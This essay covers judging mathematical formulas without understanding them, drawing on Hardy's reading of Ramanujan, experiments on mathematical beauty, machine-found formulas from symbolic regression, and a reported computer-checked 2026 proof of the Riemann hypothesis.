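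Taken literally, the argument about imagination is weak, because a true formula is easy to turn into a false one. If the 5 in the last exponent above becomes a 7, the formula looks just as impressive, but the right-hand side drops to 0.70. Hardy's argument makes more sense as a judgement about Ramanujan. Hardy could see that nobody would arrive at such formulas without a large body of theory, and the theorems Hardy had managed to prove were evidence of how reliable Ramanujan was.

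That judgement took a great deal of expertise. Hardy had to know what every symbol meant, that infinite continued fractions rarely have such neat values, and that nothing similar was in print. He understood part of each formula but not why it held. Even the choice of questions impressed him. The Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai displays some of the formulas that baffled him and quotes his remark that it was "sufficiently marvellous that he should have even dreamt of problems such as these".

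Gilbert Walker, a former Cambridge mathematics lecturer who ran India's Meteorological Department, had reacted this way before Hardy. He saw some of Ramanujan's work in 1912. By Hardy's account it had little in common with Walker's own, but Walker recognised its quality and brought Ramanujan to the attention of the University of Madras.

Recognising a great mathematician does not guarantee that each of his formulas is right. Another one that Ramanujan sent Hardy that year concerns the series

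1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) = 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴ + …

Ramanujan stated that the coefficient of xⁿ is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) [cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)]

For n = 10 this expression is 231.94, which rounds to the coefficient, 232. The rule works for every n from 1 to 19, so someone who tested only those cases would have had no reason to doubt it. At n = 20 the expression is 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the coefficient is 7,336.

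Hardy later called this false statement one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Hardy didn't rely on his first impression for long, and on 8 February he wrote back that it was "essential that I should see proofs of some of your assertions".

### A series for π

In 1914 Ramanujan published several infinite series for 1/π, which he had found around 1910 according to Borwein (2012). One of them is

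1/π = (2√2/9801) Σ (4k)! (1103 + 26390k) / ((k!)⁴ 396^(4k)), with k running from 0 to infinity

When k is 0, the factorials and the power of 396 all equal 1, so only 1103 is left in the sum. Turning the equation over gives

π ≈ 9801/(1103 × 2√2) = 3.14159273

PlanetMath's *Ramanujan's formula for pi* puts the error at about 0.00000008. The next term, with k = 1, is 24 × 27,493/396⁴, or 0.0000268. Adding it to 1103 gives π correctly to 15 decimal places. After that, raising k by one multiplies (4k)!/(k!)⁴ by nearly 4⁴ and divides the term by 396⁴. Each term is therefore about 99⁴, or 96 million, times smaller than the one before and adds about eight correct digits.

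PlanetMath also gives a much simpler series for π, 2√3 (1 − 1/(3×3) + 1/(5×3²) − …), which needs about two terms per digit. A person can see that Ramanujan's series is better for calculating π without knowing where its 1103 comes from. People can therefore judge at least a formula's usefulness without understanding it.

### Gosper's calculation

Nobody took advantage of this speed for seventy years. In 1985 the American programmer and mathematician Bill Gosper used the series to calculate 17,526,100 digits of π, a record at the time, which takes about 2.2 million terms. By then, according to the Indian magazine Bhāvanā, mathematicians had made breakthroughs in understanding why Ramanujan's series approximate π so well, but nobody had published a proof that the one Gosper used adds up to exactly 1/π.

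Gosper therefore compared his result with digits of π that Yasumasa Kanada's group had already calculated, and the first ten million agreed. A long run of matching digits is strong evidence, but it isn't normally a proof. The number e^(π√163), for instance, is within a trillionth of a whole number but isn't one.

In this case the comparison could also help prove the formula. Theory limited what kind of number could stand in the place of 1103, and a short numerical calculation pointed to 1103 itself. The true constant could still have differed from 1103 very far along in its decimals, but a simpler example shows how theory can exclude this. Two different fractions with denominators below 1,000 must differ by more than a millionth, so if two such fractions are closer than that, they are equal. The limits on Ramanujan's constants are far weaker, but they still imply that a wrong series would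 have differed from 1/π well before the ten-millionth digit.

Borwein therefore describes Gosper's calculation as completing the first proof of the series. Other mathematicians have said only that the comparison made an error extremely unlikely. In 1987, Borwein and his brother Peter gave proofs of the usual kind for all 17 of Ramanujan's series for 1/π.

The comparison did not check Gosper's last seven and a half million digits, whose correctness depended on the series being exact and the computer having made no mistakes. Nor did the comparison explain why the series works. The matching digits amounted to a proof only because some mathematicians understood the theory well enough to work out how many digits had to match.

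### Beauty ratings and brain scans

In *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (Zeki, Romaya and colleagues, 2014), fifteen mathematicians in London rated the beauty of 60 equations and gave this series the lowest rating. The mathematicians, all postgraduates or postdoctoral researchers, studied the equations at leisure and rated each from −5 (ugly) to +5 (beautiful). Two or three weeks later, they saw each equation again for 16 seconds in a brain scanner and called it ugly, neutral or beautiful. Some days after that, they rated how well they understood each one, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (profoundly).

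Ramanujan's series, which Gosper used to set his record, had the lowest average rating on the list, −0.73, on a scale where ugly counted as −1 and beautiful as +1. Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, had the highest, 0.87. So mathematicians who call an equation beautiful do not simply mean that it is useful.

Participants' understanding of an equation correlated only loosely (0.41) with how beautiful they found it. Of the 333 ratings for equations that a participant claimed to understand profoundly, 205 were "beautiful", 97 "neutral" and 31 "ugly". In the scans, one part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, was more active for equations that the participant found beautiful, even after the analysis controlled for understanding. Earlier experiments had found the same for music and paintings.

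The scans are modest evidence. Only 15 people participated, and the result narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047). The same region responds to other pleasures and rewards. At most, the scans suggest that mathematicians who call an equation beautiful are reporting a real feeling of pleasure, but they don't show what causes it.

Zeki and colleagues also gave the equations to 12 people with little mathematics beyond school, but did not scan their brains. In 645 of the 720 cases, these people reported no understanding. Some still rated a few equations as beautiful, although nine of the 12 said they had no emotional response to beautiful equations. Zeki and colleagues supposed that these people were responding to the shapes on the page. Their evidence was indirect, and came from the mathematicians, whose visual brain areas were more active for equations they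 understood less well.

The follow-up by Zeki, Chén and Romaya (2018), *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, states flatly that only people versed in mathematics can experience the beauty of its formulas. The earlier data do not quite support this, because people with no understanding of the equations still called some of them beautiful. Whether that counts as experiencing mathematical beauty is disputed.

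### What people without training can judge

In *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) thought unfamiliar notation might have been the obstacle, so they used arguments in plain language instead. One was the trick, credited to Gauss, for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on makes 50 pairs that each add to 101, so the total is 5,050. The others were the sum of an infinite geometric series, a picture proof of another sum, and the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two).

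In the first experiment, 300 people recruited online rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. Random answers would have made each painting the closest match for about 25% of people. Instead, 37% rated the geometric series most similar to a view of Yosemite, and the same share rated the pigeonhole principle most similar to a painting of the Andes. A second experiment, with 20-second clips of piano music, found a weaker pattern, with no match above 33%.

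In the third experiment, another 300 people rated the arguments and paintings on ten qualities. They found the arguments much less beautiful than the paintings, with averages of 2.6 to 4.3 out of 10 for the arguments and 7.3 to 8.5 for the paintings. How elegant people found an argument best predicted how beautiful they found it. Profundity and clarity were weaker predictors, and hardly mattered among people who hadn't studied university mathematics beyond calculus.

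Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, point out that 37% is not much consensus. Johnson and Steinerberger also report a reliability score of 0.93 for the paintings, but this score rises with the number of raters. With about 230 people left in the analysis, a score of 0.93 implies that any two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.05 on average.

Another reason not to treat these results as appreciation without understanding is that Johnson and Steinerberger chose arguments lay people could follow, and excluded anyone who got a quarter or more of the questions about those arguments wrong. The experiments show that people without much training can respond to mathematics they more or less understand, but no participant was in Hardy's position.

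In *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations*, Hayn-Leichsenring, Vartanian and Chatterjee (2021) asked 20 people studying or holding a degree in mathematics and 20 other students to sort 64 equations in ordinary notation into nine piles, from "extremely unaesthetic" to "extremely aesthetic". The reliability score was 0.84 for the mathematicians and 0.60 for the other students, which means that two mathematicians' rankings correlated at roughly 0.2 on average and two other students' at roughly 0.07. Fourteen of the mathematicians said they had considered what the equations meant, compared with seven of the other students. Only the mathematicians preferred shorter equations.

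Both groups preferred equations they already knew. Mathematicians know more equations, and often the same ones, so some of their agreement may come from familiarity rather than insight into what the equations mean.

### How far mathematicians agree

Mathematicians who read the same proof can differ sharply about it. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate how well words such as "ingenious" and "profound" described a short proof. The proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection named after an imaginary book in which Paul Erdős liked to say God keeps the perfect proofs. About 60% of the mathematicians scored it below the middle of the scale for aesthetic quality, and 32% scored it above.

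Inglis and Aberdein later repeated the test with 203 mathematicians and told a random half of them where the proof came from. On a scale from 4 to 20, pure mathematicians who knew the source gave the proof an average of 12.7, and those who didn't gave it 10.6. The source made no clear difference to the ratings of applied mathematicians and statisticians, perhaps because fewer of them knew about Erdős's book. The proof takes only a few minutes to read, so difficulty following the mathematics does not explain why the source affected pure mathematicians' ratings.

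Agreement is higher when people compare things instead of scoring them. In another experiment, 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates repeatedly chose the more beautiful of two equations, drawn from 20 on Zeki's list. The scores of the British and Chinese mathematicians correlated at 0.85, and those of the British mathematicians and the undergraduates at 0.78. These figures are for whole groups, so they leave out much of the disagreement between individuals. In a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, Sa concludes that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about what is beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes it so.

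### Beauty as enlightenment

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota argued that mathematicians who call a piece of mathematics beautiful mean that it enlightens them. Rota (1997), in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty*, notes that courses in art appreciation are common, while nobody can imagine a course in appreciating mathematical beauty. His theory explains this difference, because a gallery visitor can enjoy a painting without being able to paint, but someone who doesn't follow a proof gets no enlightenment from it.

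If Rota is right, people cannot appreciate a formula's beauty without understanding it, and the non-mathematicians in Zeki's experiment were using the word "beautiful" for something else, such as a pleasing layout. Most of them felt nothing when they saw a beautiful equation, which fits this view well. The 128 ratings of "neutral" or "ugly" for equations the raters understood profoundly show that people can understand an equation without finding it beautiful, but Rota could reply that understanding an equation is different from being enlightened by it. His critics complain that he never explained what enlightenment is, which makes such replies hard to test. Rota also held that a theorem's beauty is as objective as its truth and that mathematicians agree about both. The experiments on agreement count against that part of his view.

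Hardy's evening with the letter is a harder case for Rota's claim about beauty. Ramanujan's continued fractions did not enlighten Hardy, since he had no idea why they held, yet he was sure that they were first-rate. One answer is that his account of that evening calls them the work of a mathematician of the highest class but does not call them beautiful, and a person can tell that a formula is deep from how much it would take to explain it. Rota's claim can therefore still hold for beauty, but not for every kind of appreciation, because Hardy judged the worth of those formulas without knowing why they were true.

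Other philosophers distinguish the beauty of mathematical ideas, which takes training to see, from the beauty of how a formula looks, which anyone can enjoy. A person with no mathematics might well like the regular, staircase-like pattern of the continued fraction above, but they would like the false version with a 7 in it just as much. Enjoying a formula's appearance therefore doesn't help anyone judge whether the formula is worth having, and it would not have helped Hardy decide whether to answer the letter.

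### Taking an expert's word

Most people who believe Ramanujan's formulas are beautiful have never tried to follow one. They believe it because mathematicians say so. Philosophers call this aesthetic testimony and disagree about whether it can justify such a belief.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the sceptical view its usual name, the Acquaintance Principle. As Hopkins quotes it, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects", and Wollheim added that one person can pass them on to another only within very narrow limits. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquaintance Principle* traces the idea to Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, Kant wrote very little about testimony itself and soon turned to criticising attempts to prove from general rules that something is beautiful. If he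 was right about such proofs, a mathematician could not establish a formula's beauty by listing its merits.

Some sceptics about aesthetic testimony think it cannot give people knowledge. Others accept that it can, but think people should not form aesthetic beliefs this way, just as it would be odd to say a film is moving without having seen it. Jon Robson rejects both positions in a 2022 book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aesthetic Testimony* explains that he considers testimony about beauty no worse than testimony about most other subjects, or than looking for oneself.

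Robson's view fits how people make decisions. They visit a museum because a friend recommends it, and Hardy's opinion was a good reason for other people to take Ramanujan seriously before they had read any of his work. But someone who accepts that opinion gains only a belief about the formulas. An expert's word can supply appreciation if appreciation is just the judgement that a formula is valuable, deep or beautiful, but not if it also includes the pleasure that Zeki's mathematicians described.

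How well a listener can judge an expert's opinion also depends on what the opinion is about. Hardy thought the formulas were deep, and other mathematicians could check this by looking for the theory he believed lay behind them and seeing whether it led to new results. His opinion was much like an engineer's opinion that a bridge is sound, which others can also check. An opinion that a formula is beautiful has few consequences that anyone can check, so a listener has less evidence for deciding whether to trust it.

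The experiment with *Proofs from THE BOOK* gives the listener another reason for caution. If mathematicians rate a proof more highly when they know respected colleagues admire it, ten favourable opinions may be weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Hardy's first opinion of Ramanujan did not have this problem, because he knew nothing about the man who had written to him.

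## Eureqa's equations for a bacterium and other machine-found formulas

*Symbolic regression* is a computer search for a formula, in ordinary mathematical symbols, that fits a set of data. Ordinary curve fitting adjusts only the numbers in a form that a person has chosen, such as a straight line, but symbolic regression searches for the form as well. The program finds the formula by trial and error and produces no derivation, so a scientist has nobody to ask for a proof, whereas Hardy could ask Ramanujan for one.

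An early program of this kind was BACON, which Patrick Langley developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes how the program combined columns of data in different ways until some combination stayed constant. In Kepler's third law, for example, the constant is the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter takes 11.86 years to orbit the Sun at 5.20 times the Earth's distance. Both 11.86² and 5.20³ are about 141, so the ratio is 1, as it is for the Earth.

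In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University introduced a far more flexible program, later named Eureqa. It soon produced two equations for a bacterium, but nobody could explain the equations.

### How the search works

The user first chooses the building blocks, such as the measured variables, constants, addition, multiplication and sine. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) explain in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* that the program combines these at random into a first set of expressions, most of them useless. It scores each expression against the data, drops the worst and makes new ones from the rest. A mutation changes one piece of an expression, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. A crossover joins part of one expression to part of another. The program then scores the new expressions and repeats this for many generations.

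Schmidt and Lipson traced one such search, for the equation of an ellipse, and some of its steps are below. A perfect score is zero, and c stands for a constant whose value can differ each time it appears.

| Expression | Made by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x + x − c − y | random start | −1.42 |
| (x + x)·x − sin(y) − (x − x) | mutation | −1.09 |
| (x + y − c)·y + c·x·x | mutation | −0.30 |
| (x + y − sin(x))·y + c·x·x | crossover | −0.07 |
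| (x + y − x)·y + c·x·x | mutation | −0.01 |
| y·y + c·x·x | mutation | −0.005 |

In the fifth expression the two x's inside the bracket cancel, which leaves y² + cx², the correct form. The program reached it because a crossover happened to bring in sin(x) and a mutation happened to turn that into x. Anyone can follow each step, but the steps don't explain why the points lie on an ellipse.

A longer expression can always fit the data more closely, because it can follow the random errors as well as the pattern. A polynomial with a thousand terms, for example, can pass exactly through a thousand points. The program therefore keeps the most accurate expression it has found at each length, and Schmidt and Lipson tested these on data they had held back. For a double pendulum, accuracy jumped when expressions reached 32 symbols, and expressions almost twice as long did only slightly better. Schmidt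 and Lipson took the 32-symbol formula as the most likely law. The program produced a list of about ten formulas, and a person made the final choice.

### The pendulum experiment

Schmidt and Lipson filmed several devices from undergraduate physics with motion-tracking cameras. The hardest was the double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic. They wanted a quantity that stays the same throughout the motion, as energy does, so they set the program to look for constants. Lipson recalls in Science News' *Software Scientist* that an early version returned 42, a constant that has nothing to do with the motion.

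That answer is constant but useless, and so is sin²(x) + cos²(x), which equals 1 for any x. There are infinitely many expressions like these. To exclude them, Schmidt and Lipson required that a formula predict how fast one variable changes relative to another.

For a pendulum one metre long, with angle θ and angular speed ω in radians per second, the quantity ω² − 19.6 cos θ stays constant because it is proportional to the pendulum's energy. If the bob starts from rest at the horizontal, the quantity is zero, so at 60 degrees ω² is 9.8 and ω is 3.13. Differentiating the formula shows that the bob is then gaining speed at a rate of 9.8 sin θ/ω, or about 2.7 radians per second for each radian it falls. The program can compare this ratio with the one measured directly from the recorded motion. No ratio can be derived from the number 42. A formula that is nearly constant, such as 4.56 + 1/(100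 + θ²), also fails, because it can stay exactly constant only if θ does, and the pendulum is moving.

After 30 to 40 hours of computing, the program found the energy law of the double pendulum. Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010) says it came up with F = ma, but Schmidt and Lipson report Newton's second law only for simpler devices, and only when they supplied accelerations. When they supplied only the positions of a single pendulum, the program found the equation of a circle. The kind of law it found therefore depended heavily on the variables they chose.

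The program's results also depended on which recordings it was given. It found conservation of angular momentum when it had only recordings of fast, chaotic motion. That law is approximately true of a double pendulum at high speeds, where gravity has little effect. Recordings of slow swings alone led to small-angle approximations like the one behind the textbook pendulum formula. The program found the exact energy law only when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two sets of recordings.

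Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their program had worked without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, dispute this. For systems with more than two variables, the published scoring rule fills in some of the rates of change from the data. Hillar and Sommer showed that the candidate formula then cancels out of the calculation and leaves only the measured ratio, so every formula gets a perfect score. They inferred that Schmidt and Lipson had used a different rule, and that the most likely alternatives build in a consequence of Newton's or Hamilton's laws of motion. The journal Science rejected their comment.

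Their algebra is short and easy to check. It weakens the claim that the program started from nothing, but it doesn't make the energy law less correct. Physicists recognised the law because they already knew it, but they still had to work out what the fitted constants stood for. Schmidt and Lipson did this by simulating a hundred double pendulums with different masses and lengths and running a second search on the constants. One of them, relative to the first constant in the formula, was 19.6 divided by the length of the upper arm, where 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity.

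### Two equations for a bacterium

After news of the program spread, scientists began sending Lipson their data. One was Gürol Süel, a biologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, who had recorded how substances inside single bacterial cells rise and fall over time. He told Radiolab he had hoped to find the important principles governing the organism, and perhaps things biologists had missed.

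Süel said he got back two equations that described his data "almost immediately". Lipson said they also accounted for new data. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Data Dives Discover Natural Laws* calls them invariants, meaning combinations of measured quantities that stay constant, like the pendulum's energy, while the quantities themselves vary. Lipson described them there as "very simple, very elegant".

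Neither Lipson nor Süel knew what the equations meant. Süel said his group would look at them and think they understood them, then think maybe they didn't. He felt they were close. Lipson said, "We can't even publish it right now", because they could not publish an equation without explaining it.

Lipson and Schmidt also tried to automate the explanation. They wanted to give a program the textbook biology and have it express the new equations in terms of the old ones, but they admitted that they had little idea how. Lipson later told Cornell Alumni Magazine, in *Rise of the Machines*, that they had been "struggling for three years to understand what it means", and that he might recently have found the answer.

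Neither the equations nor an explanation of them seems to have been published. Lipson and Süel did publish a paper together, *Inverse Gillespie for inferring stochastic reaction mechanisms from intermittent samples* (Chattopadhyay, Kuchina and colleagues, 2013). According to Ju (2013), in *Computer can infer rules of the forest*, it included measurements of gene activity in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. But it used a different algorithm, which works out the likely reactions in a system from occasional samples, and Ju does not mention the two equations.

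Outsiders therefore have only the participants' word that the equations worked. The accounts also differ. Communications of the ACM says the data concerned metabolism, while Science News says they concerned cell division and growth, and mentions a single equation, simpler than one Süel had devised. None of the accounts gives the size of the errors or says how the new data differed from the old. Süel couldn't remember the equation when Radiolab asked him what it was.

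If the participants' account is right, Süel could operate the equations, since he knew which substances he had measured and could calculate one quantity from others. But neither he nor anyone else could say why the equations held or under what conditions they would fail, so they were generally opaque.

It is less clear that this was a good reason not to publish. Engineers found Manning's formula and Durand and Lesley's propeller measurements useful without a full explanation, and Kepler published his laws long before Newton explained them. If Lipson and Süel had published the two equations as empirical formulas, other biologists could have tested them and perhaps worked out what they meant.

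### Strogatz's fear and Süel's reply

Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, thought that cases like this might become normal. Horgan's *The End of Insight* quotes Strogatz's 2006 essay and takes its title from it. Strogatz began with mathematics, where some proofs had come to rely on enormous computer calculations (AI systems have since written whole proofs). Even when mathematicians can work out what is true, he wrote, "we're less and less able to understand why". He expected the same in physics, and later in biology and the social sciences.

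He explained on Radiolab that a cell has so many genes and reactions that human memory may be too limited for anyone to see how they all fit together. He pictured people as bystanders listening to an oracle whose answers they could not follow. He said there had been a period in history when humans could know why things were true, but "it may only be a moment".

Süel was more hopeful, and expected that in the end there would be "simple principles to describe even the most complicated of processes".

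The bacterium is an awkward example for both Strogatz and Süel. Strogatz was worried about complexity, but these equations were short and, by Lipson's account, elegant. The researchers could not connect them to anything they already knew about cells. Without that connection, Süel's simple formula did not tell him how the cell worked, so it was not yet the kind of simple principle he was hoping for.

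Mathematicians eventually justified both the calculus and Heaviside's operators, which lends Süel some support. But those methods are famous partly because they succeeded. Formulas that nobody can explain may never be published, as seems to have happened here, so the historical record probably makes explanation look more certain than it is.

In a later essay, published in 2018 and also quoted by Horgan, Strogatz suggested that people might program machines to explain their reasoning, which would begin "a new era of insight". He doubted that this era would last, because he expected machines to eventually advance too far for anyone to follow. Horgan is less troubled, and argues that science has always been more about power than understanding.

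### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Lipson's main evidence for the equations was that they matched the data, including new data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a wrong formula can match data very well over a limited range.

Suppose a quantity equals sin x, but a scientist measures it only for x between −0.5 and 0.5. In this range, the formula x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than 0.0003. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.01, the scientist would need about 6,000 measurements at x = 0.5, where the gap is widest, to tell the two formulas apart with reasonable confidence. At x = 3, however, sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5, so a single measurement would be enough.

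Testing on fresh data from the original range, or on part of the data held back, would not help much to choose between the two formulas, since both predict those data equally well. Preferring shorter formulas would favour sin x, but only if sine is among the building blocks.

When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from the building blocks, their program replaced the pendulum's ω² − 19.6 cos θ with ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.704θ⁴. As the pendulum climbs from its lowest point to the horizontal, ω² falls by 19.6 according to the exact formula and by 19.7 according to the substitute. For a climb all the way to the top, the figures are 39.2 and 27.2. If a push at the bottom makes ω² equal to 35, the substitute predicts that a bob on a rigid rod will go over the top, but a real one would stop at about 142 degrees and swing back.

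The source of the new data therefore determines whether the bacterium's equations passed a serious test. Data from more cells of the same kind in the same conditions would be like more values of x below 0.5. Data from starved cells, or from cells with a gene removed, would have been a harder test.

### Noise and the cost of the search

Even a perfect search can fail if the measurements are too noisy. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo used Eureqa in their research on networks and found that a slight change to their data could make it return a completely different formula. They and their colleagues built a replacement, the Bayesian machine scientist, and published it in 2020.

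It chooses the formula that compresses the data most. A thousand points along a straight line, for example, reduce to two numbers, the line's slope and its height. Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, give the quantity to minimise, the description length:

description length = B/2 − log p(f)

B grows when the formula f fits badly or has more adjustable constants. The probability p(f) is how plausible a formula of that form is before anyone looks at the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo based it on how often operations occur in the equations on Wikipedia, so a formula with a plus sign starts out more probable than one with a hyperbolic cosine.

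They still sometimes got several equally good formulas for one set of data, because the data were too noisy. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, a summary of their group's later work, explains that this method can always find the true formula when noise is low, but that past a certain level of noise, many other formulas abruptly become as plausible as the true one. Past that level, nobody could identify the true formula from the data alone, because the method already picks the most plausible one. A biologist who knows something about the mechanism, or can take more precise measurements, may still succeed.

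Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues tested an improved version on artificial data from two known systems, a population with limited room to grow and a pair of predator and prey populations. It recovered the true equations from fairly noisy data and from as few as tens of data points. With even more noise it picked wrong equations, but their predictions were off by little more than the measurement error. Someone who only wants to predict such a system in familiar conditions may therefore not need the true equation.

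Schmidt and Lipson also write that, in the worst case, search time grows exponentially with the complexity of the law. They allowed up to 128 operations in an expression, which gives about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities even before the program chooses any constants. Knowing something about the answer helps a great deal. Starting the double-pendulum search with terms from simpler systems cut it from 30–40 hours to 7 or 8.

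Science News' *Computers’ inability to find physical laws is a clue to math’s relationship* reports a more general result by the physicists Toby Cubitt, Jens Eisert and Michael Wolf. They proved that finding a system's equations of motion from measurements is NP-hard, however much data one has. An efficient method for every possible system would therefore also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Whether such a method exists is the open question known as P versus NP. The result concerns the hardest cases, and Cubitt and his colleagues suggested that the systems found in nature may be unusually easy.

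Eureqa did well in one test closer to biology. Two researchers gave Lipson the seven known equations for how yeast cells process sugar without oxygen. He and Schmidt generated data from them and added random errors, and the program recovered all seven, according to Science News. But its users could check its answer against the equations they had started with, which Süel could not do.

### Formulas that people could interpret

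Guimerà and Sales-Pardo had better luck with cells than Süel did. In 2017 they worked with the biophysicist Xavier Trepat, who had measured about a dozen characteristics of cells growing in a sheet and wanted to know what makes a cell divide. Many biologists thought a cell divides when it exceeds a certain size. Within minutes, the machine scientist produced a short formula that multiplies a cell's size by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. Quanta reports that the formula predicted division ten times more accurately than size or any other single characteristic.

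Trepat's group could make sense of this formula because they already knew both factors, and the product of the two has units of energy. The formula doesn't explain how a cell responds to that energy, but biologists can use it to decide what to investigate. The researchers published it in 2018 without mentioning the program, which they had not yet announced. Guimerà thought that no reviewer would accept a result just because an algorithm had produced it, so the researchers tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand and got the same answer.

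Laure Zanna, a climate physicist at New York University, needed a formula for the effect of small ocean eddies on large currents. She had tried neural networks, which worked very well but had thousands of parameters that she could not interpret. She then turned to sparse regression, a related method that starts with a library of possible terms and deletes the least useful ones. The resulting equation contains terms for the stretching, shearing and rotation of the water, which an oceanographer can recognise at once. Because people choose the library, the results are easier to interpret, but the method cannot find a formula that includes a term they left out.

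The astrophysicist Miles Cranmer and his colleagues trained a neural network on the positions of planets and moons over 30 years, then used symbolic regression to turn what it had learned into a formula. The formula was Newton's law of gravitation, and it predicted the motions much better than the network did. The same approach produced a new formula for the density at the centre of a cloud of dark matter. This formula fitted simulated data better than the one astronomers had been using, but Quanta's account mentions no derivation of it.

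More recent searches have continued to produce formulas for living things. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues (2025) applied their method to the growth of several species of bacteria on different nutrients. Biologists usually describe such growth with standard curves such as the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the size of the population, r is how fast it grows when there is plenty of room, and K is the largest population that the surroundings can support. Each term has a clear meaning. The new equations fit significantly better than the standard curves from the slow start of growth to the final levelling off, and they capture details that those curves miss, such as growth that speeds up twice.

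From the curves, Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues interpret these details as subtle shifts in how the bacteria grow. The equations are empirical formulas, supported by the evidence that they summarise the measurements better than their rivals do. They have not been derived from what happens inside the cells.

Biologists have few proved facts to check a growth equation against, unlike chemists with a new density functional. Chance also affects living cells more than it affects a swinging pendulum. In *Symbolic Discovery of Stochastic Differential Equations with Genetic Programming*, De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2026) extend the search to equations that include randomness, using mutation and recombination as Eureqa does.

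## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Süel had two equations that fitted his data but no explanation or proof of either. In late November 2026, number theorists had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked every step, but nobody could yet explain the proof as a whole.

### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

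ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

where s is a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. One of them is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

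These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so adding up 1/ln t for every t up to x estimates the number of primes up to x. For x = 10²⁰, the estimate is about 2.2 billion billion, which is 223 million too high. Each zero adds a wave to this error, and the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly as x^β. If every β is 1/2, the error at 10²⁰ must be below 18.3 billion. A zero with a larger real part would eventually cause much larger errors. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over how far the count can stray from the estimate.

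The *generalized* Riemann hypothesis extends the claim to related sums, called Dirichlet L-functions, whose coefficients follow certain repeating patterns. For example, the zeros of 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + … show how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with the company's model Claude. It came without a paper. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes a four-page note, which does not contain the proof, and 17,374,215 lines of computer code in 175,187 files. Reading the code at one line a second without a break would take about 200 days.

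The code is in Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking *formal proofs*. A formal proof spells out every step in a logical language, so that a computer can check it against the basic rules of logic. A mathematician writing for colleagues leaves out most of these steps.

Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That number comes from a joking footnote in which Alpöge wrote that he had generated that many pages for his own amusement, and that Theorem 1 began by noting that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a written proof has to be. A week later,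 Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the whole argument in about 700 pages.

### What the checks establish

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this proof passed on all four.

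People have to read the formal statement to check that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because no program can check that. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

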